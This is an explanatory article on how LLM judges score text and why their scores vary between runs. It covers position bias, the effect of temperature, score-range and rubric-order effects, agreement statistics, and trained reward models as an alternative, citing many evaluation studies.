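# Position bias and unstable scores in LLM judges, and scorers trained on pairs as an alternative

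## How language models grade text

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text, choose the better of two, or pick the best of several. It is usually a general-purpose model that has not been trained to grade, so the prompt has to supply the criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes how developers use such judges to measure the performance of other models, to improve models through feedback, and to label or generate data. In the last two uses, a judge's mistakes can end up in the next model.

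Language models are used as graders because open-ended questions have no answer key. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but it can't mark an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, which is what one question requests in MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the set, reviews the alternatives. Rules for grading such answers are extremely hard to write by hand. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how far an answer overlaps with a reference text, but two excellent posts about Hawaii may share few phrases. Human raters can grade the answers, and Zheng and colleagues treat their verdicts as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. A language model is quicker and can give a reason with its verdict.

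### The formats

In direct scoring, also called pointwise or absolute scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number on a stated scale. For the Hawaii question, a minimal prompt might be:

> Rate the travel post below from 1 to 10 for clarity and interest. Give a short reason, then the number.

The 2023 prompt had this format, with a longer list of qualities to consider. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is nearly the same: the judge gives its reasoning first, then a whole number from 1 to 10. Prompts like these don't define what a 7 means, so the judge has to use its own standard.

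A written rubric is an attempt to fix that standard by describing what earns each score:

> Score the post from 1 to 3. 1: it names no particular place or custom. 2: it names some but describes none. 3: it describes at least two in detail.

Rubrics come in several layouts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a list that describes each score from a prompt that names several criteria, gives a score range for each, and leaves the judge to interpret the numbers. A rubric can also be a checklist. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a judge checked each short science answer against ten claims, marking yes or no for each claim, and the total score was the number of yeses.

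In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers in one prompt and says which is better, sometimes with a tie allowed:

> Here are two travel posts, A and B. Which one fulfils the request better? Reply A, B or tie.

In their default comparison prompt, Zheng and colleagues also instruct the judge to avoid position bias and to ignore the length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

The same idea extends to longer lists:

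> Here are four travel posts, numbered 1 to 4. Give the number of the best one.

In listwise ranking, the judge puts the whole list in order. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) explains that one can also produce a ranking by sorting the numbers from direct scoring, or by comparing all the pairs and combining the results through voting or a tournament. These formats differ in what the judge sees when it decides, and most of the faults of LLM judges depend on that.

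Any of these prompts can also include a reference answer, which helps most when the judge may not know the right answer. Zheng and colleagues used reference answers for grading mathematics.

Comparing two answers shows which is better but not whether either is good, so comparison cannot replace scoring everywhere. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) names rubric-based grading and educational feedback as applications that need a calibrated absolute judgment. A student who hands in one proof needs partial credit for that proof, and there may be no second proof to compare it with.

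A trained scorer, often called a reward model, is an alternative to prompting a language model to judge text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes it as typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number for each text. Its developers train it on preference pairs (two texts labeled to show which is better) so that the better text gets the higher number. Users can take the number on its own, or compare and sort several texts by their numbers. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that, unlike a prompted judge, the scorer usually gives no explanation and its criteria come from its training data.

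### The 2023 argument for comparison

Zheng and colleagues saw drawbacks in both formats. Comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs per question, and a hundred make 4,950. Direct scoring may miss subtle differences between two particular answers. Its grades may also be unstable, as they thought absolute scores would probably shift more than comparison results if the judge model changed.

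Both objections seem plausible. On a whole-number scale, two decent answers can easily both get an 8, while a judge that reads them side by side has to look for differences. And if a new judge grades everything one point lower than the old one, a chart that spans the change shows a decline that never happened. Comparisons come out the same, because the new judge is equally harsh on both answers.

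However, the cancellation only works for changes in scoring that affect both answers equally. If the new judge is harsher on long answers in particular, a long answer will also do worse in comparisons with shorter ones. The claim covers only the replacement of one judge model by another, not repeated runs of the same judge or a change in the scale. Zheng and colleagues hedged it with "may" and "likely", and it is best read as a hypothesis. Many of the experiments on LLM judges since 2023 are relevant to it.

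Replacing the judge is a practical problem because developers keep releasing new models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call the difficulty "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When a new judge gives the same answers a different score, the score alone is not enough to explain the change. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases, or be weak on a different part of the test. The software around the judge may also have extracted or combined its verdicts differently.

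### Noise, bias and invalidity

"Unreliable" is a common complaint about LLM judges, and it can refer to at least three different faults.

A judge is noisy if it gives different results for the same prompt, such as scoring one post a 6, then an 8, then a 7. These errors have no consistent direction, so an average over several runs comes closer to the judge's typical score. Self-consistency is how much a judge agrees with itself when someone runs the same prompt again. Zhu points out that this agreement reflects only the randomness in how the model generates its output. Checking whether the verdict also depends on the wording of the instruction requires testing several wordings.

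Bias means the results lean in one direction for a reason unrelated to quality. Repeating the comparison does not remove bias, because every run leans the same way. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that always picks the answer in slot A. This judge would get a perfect score for repeatability and have the largest possible position bias.

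One form of position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by showing a judge the same two answers again in reverse order. Direct scoring cannot have this bias because the judge sees only one answer, but position can still affect the score in other ways. Xu and colleagues observe that choosing a score from a written rubric resembles answering a multiple-choice question, with the score descriptions as the options, and a model may favour the option at the top or bottom of the list. When one prompt covers several criteria, their order can matter too.

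An invalid judge gives stable but wrong results because it measures something other than what its user wants to know. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the measured quality alone, and to change its verdict when even a small edit alters that quality. For instance, a judge that checks whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence should keep its verdict when a claim is reformatted, but change it when "may improve performance in this basin" is replaced with "improves performance in all basins". Chen and colleagues prove that meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. For example, a judge that returns the same verdict for every input passes every test of stability but never detects a change.

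A judge can also be invalid because someone gave it the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case from a system of several cooperating models. The study was meant to count false assertions, but the judge counted any statement that was incompatible with the facts, even when a model was only reporting a teammate's error. The labels of three capable judges led to the same mistake under the same scoring, so a better judge would not have helped. The mistake was more common under one of the conditions that the study compared, which distorted the comparison.

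The distinction between bias and invalidity is partly a convention. In the measurement theory that Chehbouni and colleagues draw on, random error affects reliability, and all systematic error, including bias, affects validity. Separating bias from invalidity is still useful because the remedies differ. Extra runs reduce noise, and showing two answers in both orders can offset a judge's preference for one position, but if the judge was asked the wrong question, the question has to be changed.

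### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually evaluate a judge by comparing its output with human ratings. The measure they use depends on the form of the output.

Agreement between a judge's scores and human scores is usually measured with a correlation. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and is high when the two sets lie close to a straight line. Rank correlation uses only their order. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's looks at every pair of texts and subtracts the share that the two raters put in opposite order from the share they put in the same order. Both run from −1 to 1. If human raters give five posts 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and a judge gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the order is identical and the rank correlation is 1. But with a pass mark of 6, the humans pass two posts and the judge passes four. Rank correlation is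 therefore a good guide to how well a judge picks the best text, but not to how well it decides whether a text is good enough.

The simplest measure for comparisons is accuracy on labelled pairs, which is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the text labelled as better. It also works for direct scoring and trained scorers, since the text with the higher score counts as preferred. Guessing gives 50%, or about 33% if "tie" is a third possible answer, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated.

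Raw agreement can flatter a judge when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of answers deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 95% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0. In a hypothetical example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and agree on 17 of them, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If they labeled recordings at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of them. Kappa is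 therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from random ratings. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator–Krippendorff's Alpha Calculator*, explain that it is widely applicable because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and can account for how far apart two ratings are. If one treats the scores as evenly spaced numbers, the disagreement between two ratings is the square of their difference, so a 7 against an 8 counts as 1 and a 2 against an 8 counts as 36. By Krippendorff's guideline, an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, one from 0.67 up to 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor.

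Alpha measures self-consistency when the raters are five runs of one judge, and agreement with a human when they are a judge and that human. A low alpha does not identify the fault, because alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random effects, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes. Alpha also depends on the texts. When they are all about equally good, the expected disagreement shrinks, so a judge that makes the same errors gets a lower alpha than it would on more varied texts. Zhu makes the same point about a related reliability coefficient, which can reflect the set of answers more than the judge.

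Weaknesses in the human ratings also affect all comparisons with people. Chehbouni and colleagues cite SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries. Its human annotators looked at five summaries at a time and rated them from 1 to 5. Later studies had LLM judges score the summaries one by one or compare them in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and some changed or dropped the definition of the quality being rated. A low correlation with the human ratings in such a study may be due to the changed task as much as to the judge.

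## How a judge produces a score, and why repeated runs disagree

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. A judge's score is usually one token in its reply, and sometimes two. The same prompt can produce a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next because of how the model generates the reply, up to and including the score.

### From the prompt to a number

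Suppose a judge has read a rubric and a travel post, and its reply so far is "Score:". The model computes a number, the logit, for every token that could come next. It then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(s) = exp(z_s / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Here z_s is the logit of score s, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. Strictly, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, but after "Score:" nearly all the probability should fall on the numbers of the scale, so one can discard the rest. The probabilities at T = 1 are the score distribution. The software that runs the model then picks one token, such as 7, which appears in the reply.

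At a temperature of 1, the software picks each score with the probability the model assigned it. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between these probabilities. If the scores 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

Now take two answers, A and B, that the judge scores separately:

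| Score | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The judge's score distributions clearly favor A, but this preference is visible only if you look beyond the most likely score. That score is 7 for both answers, so they tie on every run at temperature zero.

With one randomly sampled score per answer, A scores higher if the result is 7 against 6, 8 against 6 or 8 against 7, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 56%. The answers tie 33% of the time, and B scores higher 11% of the time. Two such runs would give different outcomes (A ahead, a tie or B ahead) 57% of the time, even with the same judge and answers.

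The mean uses the whole distribution. It is 0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.3 for A and 6.7 for B, which preserves the preference for A, and it is the same on every run.

Many people who use a judge through a company's servers can't see the probabilities, but they can approximate the mean by running the prompt repeatedly and averaging the scores. With ten scores for each answer, A's average would be higher about 97% of the time. A majority vote wouldn't help, because the most common score for both answers is 7.

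### Mean against most likely score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the mean of a judge's score distribution is more accurate than its most likely score. They used GPT-4o and three much smaller models as judges, on two sets of answer pairs with human labels, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9. A correct preference earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test set.

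Using the mean score instead of the most likely one improved direct scoring by a large amount for a change that adds no cost. When GPT-4o gave its score without writing any reasoning, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.0% to 88.0%. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Ties explain nearly all of the gain from using the mean score instead of the most likely score. The most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and on those pairs, comparing the means identified the better answer 72% and 69% of the time. A tie counts as half a point, so replacing that with 0.72 on 17% of the pairs should add about 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o. The same calculation gives about 6.7 for Llama. The measured gains were close to this, at 4.0 and 7.1. Even on a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied on 20% of the pairs for GPT-4o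 and 24% for Llama.

Other ways of using the full distribution did about as well. One takes the chance that a score sampled for A beats a score sampled for B and subtracts the chance of the reverse, which gives 0.56 − 0.11 = 0.45 in the example above. On RewardBench, this method was within half a point of the mean for both judges. Keeping the distribution therefore matters more than the choice of how to summarize it.

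Wang and colleagues also compared the formats, and their results count against the 2023 case for comparison. GPT-4o's best result on RewardBench was 90.5% when it read both answers and named the better one, and 88.0% with direct scoring. The smaller judges often did better with direct scoring. Llama's best results were 79.3% for direct scoring and 74.2% for naming a winner, and Mistral 7B's were 72.1% and 63.9%. The researchers suspect that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of the second answer. There were exceptions, such as Mistral on MT-Bench, which reached 80.4% when it read both answers in one prompt and scored each of them, compared with 74.0% for direct scoring.

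### Reasoning before the score

Many prompts ask a judge to explain itself before it gives a number. The number then depends on the explanation, and the chance of a score s is

P(s) = Σ_r P(r) × P(s | r)

where r stands for each explanation that the judge might write. An explanation that praises the post's detail makes an 8 likely. One that complains about clichés makes a 6 likely. By the time the judge reaches "Score:", it has committed itself to one of these, so the distribution at that point can be narrow even if the judge could easily have argued the other way.

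Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed judges' score distributions on RewardBench. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. A narrower distribution gives the mean less information to use. When judges gave scores, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. In direct scoring, dropping the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama, but by only 0.6 percentage points for GPT-4o. Reasoning usually helped the smaller judges when they had to choose the better response instead of giving scores.

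These tests used a single explanation for each judgment, written by the model at temperature zero. Averaging over several explanations might restore much of the lost spread, but Wang and colleagues did not try it. Their result is evidence against reading a distribution after one explanation, and weaker evidence against reasoning in general.

If reasoning moves the uncertainty out of the score and into the explanation, judges that write out their reasoning should vary more from run to run than judges that don't. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found this pattern in comparisons. GPT-4.1 judged the same two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, at temperature zero and with each pair shown in both orders. On an unchanged rerun, 17.7% to 21.2% of the outcomes changed under instructions that asked for reasoning, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when the judge gave only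 a label.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the usual label-only prompt also dropped the instructions to draft a reference answer and look for errors. The label-only prompt also produced many more ties, 43.5% of outcomes compared with 18.5%, so part of its steadiness came from the judge not picking a winner.

### Temperature zero

The usual advice for getting repeatable scores is to set the temperature to zero. In the example with A and B, both answers then get a 7 every time. But the judge's underlying probability for that 7 is still only one half, and repeated runs no longer show this uncertainty.

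*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, summarises a statistical argument by Miller against using temperature zero. Take a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the results of one run have a variance of 1/4. Differences between questions account for 1/12, and randomness in each answer accounts for the other 1/6, which repeated runs can average away. At temperature zero, every chance below one half becomes 0 and every chance above it becomes 1. The variance is still 1/4, but it now comes entirely from differences between questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it. Temperature zero can also bias the result, as when A's mean of 7.3 becomes a 7.

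Even at temperature zero, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a logit. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two tokens have nearly equal logits, the last digits decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. *GYROval* cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. With code designed to give the same result whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. Such code slows the model's output by roughly a third, and companies that offer models over the internet do not currently promise identical replies to identical requests.

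How much variation remains depends on the judge:

- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still had a rate of 50%.
- In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges each marked 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature zero. Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

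All three alphas in the bar-exam study exceed 0.80, the level Krippendorff considers satisfactory. So when a recent model scores directly at temperature zero, the noise can be quite small, even if some remains.

### Labels and comparisons vary too

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that yes/no labels and comparisons are unstable too, not just numerical scores. Three open models each judged the same material three times at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, a collection of news summaries, the judge labeled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. On MT-Bench, it compared two conversations and could declare a tie. The accuracy figures below are for SummaC and are the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

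| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the alphas reaches 0.80. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Adding examples to the SummaC prompt, or asking the judge to think step by step, barely changed the alphas.

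The study tested numerical scores only on SummEval, where the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 for four qualities. DeepSeek and Qwen had good self-agreement on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had poor self-agreement on fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that self-agreement was much lower in the MT-Bench comparisons than on either set of summaries. Comparing answers is therefore not enough to make a judge repeatable, though this doesn't prove that comparison is the noisier format, since the tasks also differed.

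The accuracy columns give only weak support to the researchers' conclusion that turning sampling off harms performance. The losses were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs. The evidence that a majority vote helps is stronger, with gains of 2.3, 2.5 and 1.2 points. A vote suits yes/no labels better than scores, because yes/no labels have no middle value for it to discard.

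In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested both formats with the same four judges. Each judge stayed at one version and temperature zero, and repeated every judgment ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judges compared the answers of ten models with those of a fixed older model. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how often two runs disagreed about the verdict or, for MT-Bench, about which of two models scored higher on a question.

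| Judge | Comparison, Arena-Hard | Comparison, AlpacaEval 2 | Direct scoring, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | (incomplete) | 14.71% |

Direct scoring was less stable than comparison for every judge, but the comparisons were probably easier. They matched recent models against 2023 versions of GPT-4, while the MT-Bench column covers all 45 pairings of the ten recent models, some of which are very close in quality. The choice of judge mattered far more than the format. Sonnet 4.5 changed its Arena-Hard verdicts about 40 times as often as Haiku.

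### Close calls and totals

The changes are concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Yorke found a similar division with GPT-4.1. When one run called an exact tie, the outcome changed between two other runs in 43.4% of cases, compared with only about 5% when that run showed a strong preference. This fits the worked example, in which A and B change places because their score distributions overlap, which could not happen if one answer always scored 5 and the other always scored 8.

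Overall scores vary much less between runs than individual verdicts do. Three runs of Yorke's default instructions gave one model overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, although an average of 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between runs. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards that model and 49 moved away, so the changes nearly cancelled out. A developer can therefore still use the judge to find out which of two models is better overall, but not to produce individual training labels, because errors in single verdicts don't cancel out.

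A small shift in the total can change a model's place in a crowded ranking. Yorke placed the three runs among the published results of 27 other models, and the same model came 11th, 7th and 11th. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini's top three models were the same in all ten runs, but Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. However, Ayyagari estimated that even a perfectly repeatable judge would leave nearly as many neighbouring places in doubt as the real judges do, because the benchmark has a limited number of prompts.

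Some scoring tasks produce little noise even at temperatures above zero. *ListQA* (2026) tests factual questions whose answers are lists. Its judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 9,045 answers from each of three models, five times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, and each model's overall score varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores probably vary less when a judge checks facts in a list than when it rates writing style.

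A judge's average scores can also keep texts in the right order even when its individual scores vary between runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rated each of 30 replies for flattery five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of its repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between its average scores and the intended level of flattery stayed near 0.88. The replies were easy to rank because they came from only three widely separated levels.

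### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A judge can give an answer the same score on every run and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. However, the correlation between each model's scores and the average of nine human raters was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Vague human standards can't explain these low correlations, because the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. Llama was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate, scoring answers 23 points too high on average. The study is small, and all the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to stronger judges and better answers.

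The largest of these studies covers essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score 977 Portuguese essays three times each, on the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Statistical analysis split the variation in the scores into parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2% |
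| Some judges being harsher than others overall | 16.7% |
| Judges differing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 7.8% |
| Judges differing about particular topics | 1.0% |

Extra runs reduce only the 7.8%, a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three runs lowers that standard deviation to 25. Averaging does not change how harsh each judge is, so, in Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The judges ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them.

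Much of the run-to-run variation was also avoidable. The main tests used a temperature of 0.7, and a further test at temperature zero indicated that sampling had caused between 38% and 100% of the variation, depending on the judge. Temperature hardly changed the judges' average harshness. Two trained people had marked four sets of English essays, and the best judge came closer to their marks than they came to each other's on only one set.

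Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way as a judge's agreement with itself. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges and three people rated analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, yet each judge's rank correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The human scores are weak evidence too, because when people agree so little, their average is noisy and even an excellent judge would correlate poorly with it.

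*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared the variation between runs with the variation between judges. GPT-4o Mini's scores varied over ten runs despite temperature zero and a fixed random seed, but the spread between three different judges was two to four times as large. The researchers read the cases on which the judges differed most and found that, when scoring whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini rejected any causal link the source did not state outright, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted links a reader could infer. Each judge applied its own standard fairly consistently, so more runs would have made each judge's score more precise without removing the disagreement.

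## How the score scale and the rubric's layout move a score

A judge's standard also depends on details of the prompt that are unrelated to the answer. A score can change with the range of numbers the judge may use, the order and names of the options in the rubric, and the order of the criteria when one prompt covers several.

### The range of allowed numbers

Moving a five-point scale from 1–5 to 2–6 should add one to every score. The texts would stay in the same order, so the judge's rank correlation with human raters would not change.

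Shifting the score range can substantially change how well a judge's scores agree with human scores. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested three small Llama 3 models and three small Qwen2.5 models on SummEval's news summaries, using four five-point ranges: 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation with human scores for coherence was 0.31 on the 1–5 scale, 0.26 on 2–6 and 0.43 on 3–7.

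This probably happens because models favour particular numbers. On the 2–6 scale, the 3B and 8B Llama models strongly favoured 4, while the 3B and 7B Qwen models favoured 2, the worst score. On the 0–4 scale, where 2 is the middle, these Qwen models again gave 2 the highest probability, although human raters chose 3 most often. The models therefore seem to favour a digit at least partly for itself, regardless of the quality it represents.

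Related models share such habits, so one model can help to correct another. In contrastive decoding, the main judge and a smaller "assistant" from the same family both read the prompt, and the software picks the score with the highest value of

log p_main(s) − λ log p_asst(s)

Here p_main and p_asst are the probabilities that the two models assign to score s, and λ sets how much the assistant counts. Suppose the main judge gives the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so it would normally answer 4. The assistant is a poor judge but shares the bias toward 4, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the three values are −0.46, −0.58 and −0.05, so the result is 5, the score with the highest value.

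Contrastive decoding changes only the rule for picking the score. Despite its name, it doesn't train either model on pairs of better and worse texts.

The table shows rank correlations with human coherence scores, before and after the correction.

| Range | Llama 8B alone | Llama 8B, 1B assistant | Qwen 14B alone | Qwen 14B, 3B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
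| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

Qwen's average rose by a relative 11.7%, but nearly all of that came from the two unusual ranges. On the ordinary 1–5 scale the correction made no real difference to Qwen, and on two ranges it slightly lowered Llama's correlation. When Fujinuma replaced Qwen's 3B assistant with the 7B model, the correlation on 1–5 fell from 0.470 to 0.282, apparently because the better assistant shared the main judge's correct judgments as well as its biases, and the formula subtracted both. The method also requires access to both models' probabilities.

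A second correction directly measures how much a model overuses certain numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked each model for a random number within the score range. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability, so they lowered the logits of the numbers the model overused and raised the others. When the request for a random number came after the grading instructions, the average rank correlation of five open models with human scores rose from 0.344 to 0.380 for the coherence of summaries, but only from 0.130 to 0.138 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The overused numbers differed between models, tasks and ranges, so a user would have to repeat the measurement for each new combination.

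### Newer judges and odd ranges

Those were small models. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 judges, including GPT-5.4, on 13 score ranges, from the usual 0–5 to unusual ones such as 0.74–1.48, and rescaled all scores to 0–100. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 14.2% of scores on the other ranges differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on 0–5. Some of this must be ordinary variation between runs, since one step on a 0–5 scale is 20 points after rescaling. But average scores also changed, even between common scales. On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini gave an average score of 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100.

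One of the most extreme results came from a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, on which GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0. A 7.0 presumably stood for top marks or close to it, but it becomes only 80 when rescaled to 0–100. As a result, 81.5% of the scores were more than 10 points away from those given on the 0–100 scale. A scale of 1.3 to 2.04 looks just as strange but changed the scores little, because the judge's most common score, 2.0, is almost the maximum.

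One remedy is to tell the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. With this instruction, the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that moved by more than 10 points fell from 93.7% to 28.6% for programming problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% for Arena-Hard's open-ended questions. Listing the permitted scores helped less.

Stronger judges' scores generally changed less when the range was unusual. On science and mathematics questions, changing the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Size alone doesn't predict this well, since the figure was 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 15.7% for the much smaller Qwen3 8B.

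The evidence conflicts on which ordinary scale is best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Unlike rank correlation, this measure of agreement falls when one rater is harsher than another. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a ten-point scale best. GPT-4's rank correlation with human scores on SummEval was 0.428 on 1–10, 0.383 on 1–100 and 0.339 on 1–5.

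Ties probably explain part of the conflict. The 2024 judges had to give whole numbers, so a five-point scale produced many ties, whereas the 2026 raters could use fractions. When Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten scores for each summary, which also breaks ties, the gap closed (0.397 on 1–5 and 0.389 on 1–10). A very fine scale doesn't help much if the judge uses little of it. On 1–100, the judges rarely went below 60 and gave 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring scores such as 92.

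### The order of the score options

A judge picks from a rubric's descriptions as it would from multiple-choice options, so it may favour one because of its place in the list. This is hard to notice in normal use because most rubrics run from the lowest score to the highest, which makes a bias towards the last place look like lenient scoring.

To separate the two, Xu and colleagues moved the scores around. For a three-point rubric, their method would use six orders:

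- 1, 2, 3
- 2, 3, 1
- 3, 1, 2
- 3, 2, 1
- 2, 1, 3
- 1, 3, 2

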